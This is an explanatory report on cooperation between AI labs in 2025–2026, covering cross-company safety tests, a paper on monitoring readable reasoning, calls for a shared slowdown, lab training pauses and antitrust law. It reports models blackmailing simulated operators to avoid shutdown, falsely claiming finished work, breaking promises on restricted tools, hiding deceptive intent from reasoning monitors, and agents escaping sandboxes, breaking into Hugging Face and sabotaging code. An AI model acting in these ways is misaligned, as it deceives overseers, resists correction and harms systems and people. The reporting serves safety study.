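In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to the public. OpenAI (2025) reports that both labs relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API.

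OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying rules | Users try to extract a secret password or talk the model out of its instructions | Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on the password; Claude did slightly better than o3 at keeping to instructions |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | Claude scored a little lower than o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
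| False statements | Factual questions without access to the web | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 simulated tasks that tempt a model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models differed little overall |

On one set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The Claude models made fewer errors because they answered less often. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music but only 33% of those about history.

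OpenAI designed the scheming tasks with Apollo Research, a safety organisation. In one, testers gave a model a programming task it could not complete and checked whether it would claim to have finished. In another, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a situation where the tool would help. Over 100 runs, a model that cheats 5% of the time will usually have a measured rate between 1% and 9%, so small differences on a single task mean little. Some models also recognised that they were being tested.

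Anthropic looked mainly for harmful behaviour in long simulated conversations and invented scenarios. It found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked worse than either Claude model. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan Terror Attacks* describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helping simulated users plan attacks, often after only a direct request. Every model sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid a shutdown. In scenarios designed to test for blackmail, o3 attempted it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

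These tests do not rank the models fairly. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known tendencies. A rival's model might do well on such a test because it has different weaknesses. Anthropic also left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported.

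The exchange was still useful, partly because it exposed faults in the tests. When OpenAI staff read the jailbreak results, they found that their automatic grader often marked a safe answer as a failure if the model redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing. The errors affected every model but were more common with Claude. A lab that tests only its own models may not notice that its grader is tuned to their style.

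It also gave both labs a way to publish unflattering results. If only one company admits that its models help with planning attacks, it may lose customers to a competitor that kept quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic both published on 27 August, so neither faced this risk alone. This reduced the disadvantage of being careful that Askell and colleagues describe.

The publication came too late to affect the release of any model in the exercise. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, neither of which was included in the exercise. To change a release decision, a rival's tests would have had to take place before launch, which would have meant showing a competitor an unfinished product.

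*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025, after finding that OpenAI engineers had used its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI described its use as ordinary benchmarking and safety work. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that OpenAI had compared the models on coding, writing and questions about self-harm. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But the two companies had no simple way to separate permitted tests from forbidden ones, because the same comparison can reveal both how safe a rival's model is and how to beat it.

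Testing across companies has continued in other forms. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) covers models from six developers and describes cases of AI agents sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Testers can do such work without an agreement between the developers when the models are publicly available.

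### A shared position on readable reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which argued that this text gives people a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI. On hard tasks a model may need to write down its intermediate steps, so a person or another program can read them and catch a plan to cheat.

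The authors described several ways that people could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers may lead a model to develop a shorthand that people can't follow. If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide its intentions. New designs might also let models reason in internal numbers without writing anything down. The authors asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release it.

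OpenAI's tests that summer illustrate both parts of the argument. o3's reasoning was usually explicit when it planned to lie, which made it easier to catch, but some of that reasoning had become strings of words with little obvious meaning. Claude Opus 4 was often harder to interpret because it tended to avoid words associated with deception, even when it was misleading someone.

Signing the paper required little change from the labs, since they were already building models that reasoned in text. Following its advice would be much harder if a less readable method produced better models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI says it did not intend this. The change broke no promise, because the researchers had made recommendations on their own behalf and had not committed their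 employers to them. It also suggests that good intentions may not be enough to keep reasoning readable, since a lab can lose it without deciding to give it up.

### Which steps cost little, and which nobody tried

Joint papers, briefs on good practice and warnings about jailbreaks required the least sacrifice from companies. The cross-tests required more, because each lab accepted public criticism from a competitor, though neither revealed an unreleased product. The promise made in Seoul to abandon a model that a company could not make safe could require the most, but by the end of 2025 no signatory had announced abandoning a model for this reason.

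The labs were more willing to accept scrutiny from outsiders than from one another. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, in which third-party audits had much more support than scrutiny by other labs. The institute played a role similar to that of Bostrom's neutral third party. In 2026 the labs began to plan their own standards body.

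As far as the public record shows, the labs never tried a joint pause of any length in these years. They did not tell one another about large training runs in advance, let competitors test unreleased models, or adopt a common threshold at which all of them would have to stop. Nor did they try smaller experiments, such as an agreement between two labs to hold back comparable models for two weeks while an outside body finished testing both. This would have cost them little compared with a six-month pause, and they would have learned whether each could confirm that the other was waiting.

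## 2026: Lab leaders call for a common slowdown

No frontier lab stopped training when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) said, within nine hours of each other, that AI development should slow down. They favoured "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

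Lab leaders endorsed a slowdown many times in 2026, and labs made several pauses of their own, but they reached no agreement on speed. A leader can endorse a slowdown in a single post, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing its lead. An agreement would protect each lab's position, but rival labs would have to accept it and be able to check that the others were complying.

### What the employees asked for

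Two months earlier, staff at the frontier companies had published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures at one point and 1,386 later. Senior leaders also signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for such a slowdown.

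The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down. The 2023 letter had demanded an immediate pause, but people who thought a slowdown was premature could sign this one. It still went further than the 2015 open letter on safety research, because its signatories accepted that a slowdown might become necessary and that no lab was likely to manage it alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Common knowledge matters if the labs are in a stag hunt, because a lab that sees a rival's chief scientist ask for a way to slow down has some reason to expect restraint from that rival, though an employee's signature does not bind the employer. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more pessimistic,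 writing that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, but OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks.

### Amodei's reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

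The other was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei argued that a more capable group with equally bad aims could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

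He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. In his view, using them to study the dangers of powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

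Amodei's comparison revives the old dispute over whether safety work can be done before the systems exist. His own *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had favoured an early start. His later argument is about when a delay is most useful. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both the informative models of 2026 and the more dangerous ones to come, leaving researchers no more time between the two. Slowing down in 2026 would lengthen that interval. The argument is weaker for laws and inspection methods, so six more months in 2023 might still have produced some of the tools the employees found missing in 2026.

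Political pressure had also grown. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) describes public anger about data centres, members of Congress who wanted to act before the November elections, and a push by Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw the most advanced AI. He suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. These pressures help explain why rival leaders spoke up on the same day, but they don't show that Amodei's technical reasons were wrong.

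### The three steps and the replies

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives independent assessors, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
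2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

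A company can take the first step alone, but the third depends on governments that have little reason to trust one another. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible global agreement would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected it to be harder to get rival countries to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. AI is much harder to count than missiles, which weakens the comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this point about counting in another context.

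Musk replied first, an hour after the essay appeared, writing that "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, although he had signed the 2023 letter. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators a great idea and saying OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. According to ABC News, he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman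 had already used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

Musk's and Hassabis's replies contained no such promise. Nobody had yet settled how much to slow down, and each leader could imagine a pace that suited his own company.

### Will other countries catch up?

The most common objection was that a slowdown in the United States would let China catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised this objection and also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules to suit themselves.

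Amodei had largely accepted the point about China. He wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as American companies' lead allowed, because if they slowed further, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. He still expected that lead to allow a useful slowdown.

If American labs slow down while Chinese labs carry on as before, the time they gain equals the lead they give up. Suppose the American labs are nine months ahead and drop to half speed. The Chinese labs draw level after 18 months, when the American labs have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained them nine months. At three-quarters speed their lead would last three years, but they would still gain only nine months.

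*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, democracies acting alone could gain at most a year, the lower end of the year or two he wanted. Gaining more time would require a bigger lead or China's cooperation.

Amodei wanted the United States to keep its controls on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Anthropic had argued earlier in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and that export controls had helped give them a substantial advantage in computing power. Keeping the controls may conflict with seeking cooperation, since a country under tighter controls has less reason to trust a proposal to slow down. Even so, the White House took steps in September towards a hotline on which the two countries could report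 AI incidents to each other.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a follower can train its models on a leader's outputs or steal the leader's model outright. If Chinese labs rely partly on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. However, the lead would also be easy to lose, because rivals could copy or steal the leader's models.

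Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws a different conclusion from the small American lead. His group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. No country's lead is that long, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. If he is right that another year or two is enough, the lead may provide much of the time needed, but if Lifland is right, a slowdown by democracies alone will mostly use up the time they have to negotiate.

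People also disagree about how hard China is racing. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China had the same doubts, while Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to build superintelligence. Both could be true, because a country can develop AI quickly for its factories and army without pursuing superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race that it might lose and that might lead to war or to humanity losing control of AI.

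### Does racing help the racer?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is generally against the interests of even the country most likely to win. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then lower the payoff for a race between the two from 2 to 1, because they think supporters underestimate the danger. In one of their arguments, they respond to the claim that slowing AI would also slow safety work because researchers need powerful models to study. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if the race keeps developers from stopping when a model fails.

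Another argument is that solving the technical problem would not be enough. People could still misuse an AGI that did exactly what they told it to, and a country that feared domination might attack its rival before the rival finished building one. Preventing such disasters takes laws and treaties, which are harder to speed up than computer programs.

Lowering that one payoff does not end the dilemma. Racing still gives a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The case for restraint therefore also depends heavily on whether the first country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, as the lone racer's payoff of 4 assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such dominance might require a very large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging data centres.

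If this doubt reduced the lone racer's payoff to 2.5, the countries would be in a stag hunt with the same two-thirds threshold as the two labs described at the start, and assurance could be enough to stop the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on their exact numbers, and are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Their argument best supports trying for an agreement before assuming one is impossible.

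It applies less well to companies, because a lab can earn a great deal from being a few months ahead, even if that lead never lets anyone dominate the world.

### Should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the people in charge of the plan. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere, but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

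Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects the industry to win over evaluators who lack that backing. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, he argues, their money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop a huge accounting fraud.

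Amodei replies that he wants the government involved. His November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm its carelessness caused.

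These rules would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors, so the programme as a whole does not seem to be a bid for advantage. But Karpf's objection still has force, because the rules are only proposals and Amodei was helping to write them for his own industry. Karpf would prefer agencies to use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

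Sacks and Karpf both suspected that the labs were acting in their own interest, but they wanted opposite things. A lab could satisfy Sacks by slowing down voluntarily, while Karpf would see this only as confirmation that companies were still deciding for themselves how careful to be.

### What the labs did alone

OpenAI had begun to slow down before the September endorsements. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safety policy then required it to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards.

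Later that month OpenAI went further and paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) says this followed the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models for two weeks, then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

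Liu also reports doubts from online commenters, who asked what evidence would show outsiders that OpenAI had met its safety requirements. They suggested that a lab might call a pause a safety measure to explain away a disappointing training run. OpenAI had a motive to look responsible, but it also faced pressure to keep going because its investors were complaining that revenue was growing too slowly.

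In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months. The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, reports that on 20 September an agent got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI said it would abandon that training run and begin a new one with more safety measures. The pause covered internal work only, so customers could keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it might have to pause again.

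Anthropic had made changes after incidents of its own. According to Qianlong, the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's best-known delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it better from theft. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

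Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it suspected its model slightly understated the effect. These judgements are compatible. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could do Anthropic a lot of commercial harm. But AI as a whole would advance almost as fast, because Anthropic delayed only pretraining and continued its other research. The estimate also leaves out the main benefits Anthropic wanted from the delay, a safer model and better security.

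The group expected a larger effect from waiting periods, which stop a company from immediately using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei's proposed law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives the group's median estimates of how long each rule would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
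| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The 14-day figures assume that developers keep the rule throughout the time when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic had promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The group called its estimates highly uncertain, but they suggest that a modest rule applied to every new model would slow AI more than a single, longer delay to one model.

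### The White House accord

The labs came closest to a common agreement on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

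None of these commitments sets a common pace, so a signatory could keep them all and still train its next model as fast as its computers allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the end of November OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on limits to AI capability, but the companies had still not agreed on any.

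## 2026: Competition law and agreements between labs

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is one obstacle to a common pace, because the labs might break it by agreeing to one. The law exists to make companies compete, since customers usually gain when companies try to outdo each other and lose when rivals agree to hold back, as when bakers agree to bake less bread. On its face, an agreement among AI labs to improve their models more slowly looks similar.

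The two-lab game described at the start shows why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. If the players were two shops, "careful" would mean high prices and "fast" would mean low ones. An agreement to keep prices high would benefit both shops at their customers' expense, so competition law deliberately keeps them in a prisoner's dilemma by forbidding it. A safety agreement would remove the same dilemma for the labs, but it would be good for everyone else only if the extra safety were worth more than the lost competition.

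The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, and the department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue, as can customers and rival businesses, who bring most antitrust cases and can recover three times their losses. Even a sympathetic administration therefore can't promise the labs that they won't be sued.

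### When an agreement breaks the law

Section 1 covers only agreements. A lab may slow down as much as it likes on its own, even if it does so because it has seen a rival slow down. But a shared understanding between competitors counts as an agreement, even without a written contract.

Courts judge agreements by two standards, which Felstead describes in his 2025 paper on collaboration between frontier labs. They condemn some kinds "per se", such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They don't ask about motives or effects in these cases, because judges have found that such agreements almost always do harm. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of standard can decide a case, because companies can present evidence of benefits only under the rule of reason.

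Judges sometimes apply the rule of reason even to limits on output. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court did so because sports teams can't sell a match without agreeing on rules. It also said that judges should hesitate to condemn arrangements they have little experience with. AI labs could use that argument, since no court has ruled on a safety pact between them. The argument about sports rules would be harder to use, because labs already sell models without any agreement on pace.

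Safety is hard to use as a defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful, a question for Congress. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

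Labs could still argue that by working together they give customers a better product than any of them could offer alone. That argument would fit an agreement to make models more reliable much better than one to reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, because most of the people protected by the second agreement would not be the labs' customers. Askell and colleagues had argued that market pressure does least for those people, so the legal case for cooperation is weakest for agreements that may be needed most.

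### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose one of lab A's agents escapes from its test environment through a flaw in widely used software, and lab A sends lab B an incident report describing the flaw. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason and find little to object to, since lab B can fix the problem and no customer loses anything. But if the report also mentions that lab A's next model will launch in March at a certain price, lab B can adjust its own plans, and the two may compete less without ever agreeing to. A careful lab would leave such details out, or send the report through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum.

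Fear of competition law has nevertheless held up even this kind of exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that the Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and American labs want to stop Chinese companies from doing this to their models. The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which wants Congress to change the law and so has an interest in stressing the obstacle. The article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

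**Adopting a common test.** Two labs that develop a shared test for help with biological weapons are doing joint research, and each can still decide what to do about the results. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects much of this work. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to bodies that develop standards. If these groups notify the government, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover shared methods of attacking models to find their weaknesses. But the guarantee for joint ventures applies only to work under a contract, so two researchers who compare notes on the phone may not qualify.

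Companies can also abuse a common test to exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with new members whose votes kept a rival plastic product out of a safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a company involved could be liable. A test that required a very large computing cluster could also shut out small AI developers, whether or not the big labs intended it.

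**An agreement to hold back a model until it passes a test** keeps a product off the market, so it could count as a restriction on output. Whether it does depends largely on how the labs arrange it. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme, in which several developers pause after a failed test, has four versions, and the table gives Felstead's view of each.

| Version | How it works | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
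| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when a party's model fails | Considerable risk that a court condemns it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor to pause if its own or another lab's model fails | Still risky, but independent and objective tests help the case for the rule of reason |
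| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes labs pause | No violation |

Using an auditor does not remove the problem, because lab B would still stop work when lab A's model failed. It would be legally safer for each lab to promise to hold back only its own failing model. The labs could then describe the test as a minimum quality standard, and customers would still get every model that met it.

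OpenAI's promise in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it has a similar weakness. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might be an unlawful agreement to limit output.

**Slowing research.** An agreement to cap how fast every lab improves its models carries the most legal risk of the four. It would restrict safe models along with dangerous ones, and it would directly limit competition to innovate, which benefits customers. On Felstead's reading, the 1993 law would not help because its exclusions cover development pauses.

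In an unflattering precedent, the Department of Justice in 1969 accused the big American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. Their alleged agreement kept a protection from the public, whereas AI labs would be delaying a possible danger. But a court would have to judge how dangerous the next AI models are to distinguish the two cases, and the labs' own researchers disagree about that.

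### European law

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined these tensions in a 2021 article, *AI & Antitrust*, with a focus on EU law. They asked which forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI developers might conflict with competition law, and suggested ways to reduce the conflict. The leading labs did not yet have chatbots to sell, so the questions were still largely hypothetical.

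Article 101 of the EU's main treaty is stricter than the Sherman Act in one respect, because it expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement.

But under EU law, companies can in principle defend any kind of agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves real competition in place. Many joint research projects qualify for an exemption automatically, but competitors generally do so only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The leading labs would probably exceed that. Because they all sell in Europe, they would still have to comply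 with EU law even if they were exempt from American law.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate discussions between labs or at least enable them. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part in them.

Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption was largely about steps a lab can take without asking a competitor. These include admitting embedded evaluators, improving its security and pausing its own training, so he was right that the law is no excuse for doing nothing. But none of these steps assures a lab that its rivals will slow down too, and lawyers worry about the conversations between labs that could provide that assurance.

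In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, had already warned companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the idea of a waiver. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies by keeping challengers out of the market. Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

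His suspicion makes most sense when applied to the two requests together. An exemption alone would be a poor way to protect a lead, because smaller companies could catch up if only the leading labs agreed to slow down. Regulation that also held back the smaller companies would let every company keep roughly its current place. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would protect the leaders less than one that required expensive paperwork from every start-up.

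Politicians of different views were also unconvinced. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who favours strict rules for technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. The request went well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described, which helps explain the administration's reaction.

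Critics of corporate power agreed with the administration about the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but proposed a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

### Subscribers sue

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow their progress, mostly on 12 September, when three leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that subscribers would then get less for their money than if the companies had competed.

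The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object only to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint.

An agreement may be difficult to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The statements of 12 September contained no speed limit, starting date or penalty. Hassabis said that the details needed work, and Altman announced steps that OpenAI could take alone. The complaint also cites the July statement, in which employees asked the government to support an international effort, but American courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together.

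The plaintiffs do have some evidence. A company rarely wants to announce that its products will improve more slowly, because customers may leave, so four such announcements in one day suggest that each leader expected the others to follow. If the labs are in a stag hunt, the statements they need to build trust could also be evidence of an unlawful understanding.

The subscribers who sued would also have to show harm. They filed only six days after the alleged agreement, too soon for it to have had much effect on any product. OpenAI had also slowed some of its work in August for its own reasons. The subscribers would have to separate the effects of that slowdown from those of any agreement, and then estimate how much the products would have improved without the agreement.

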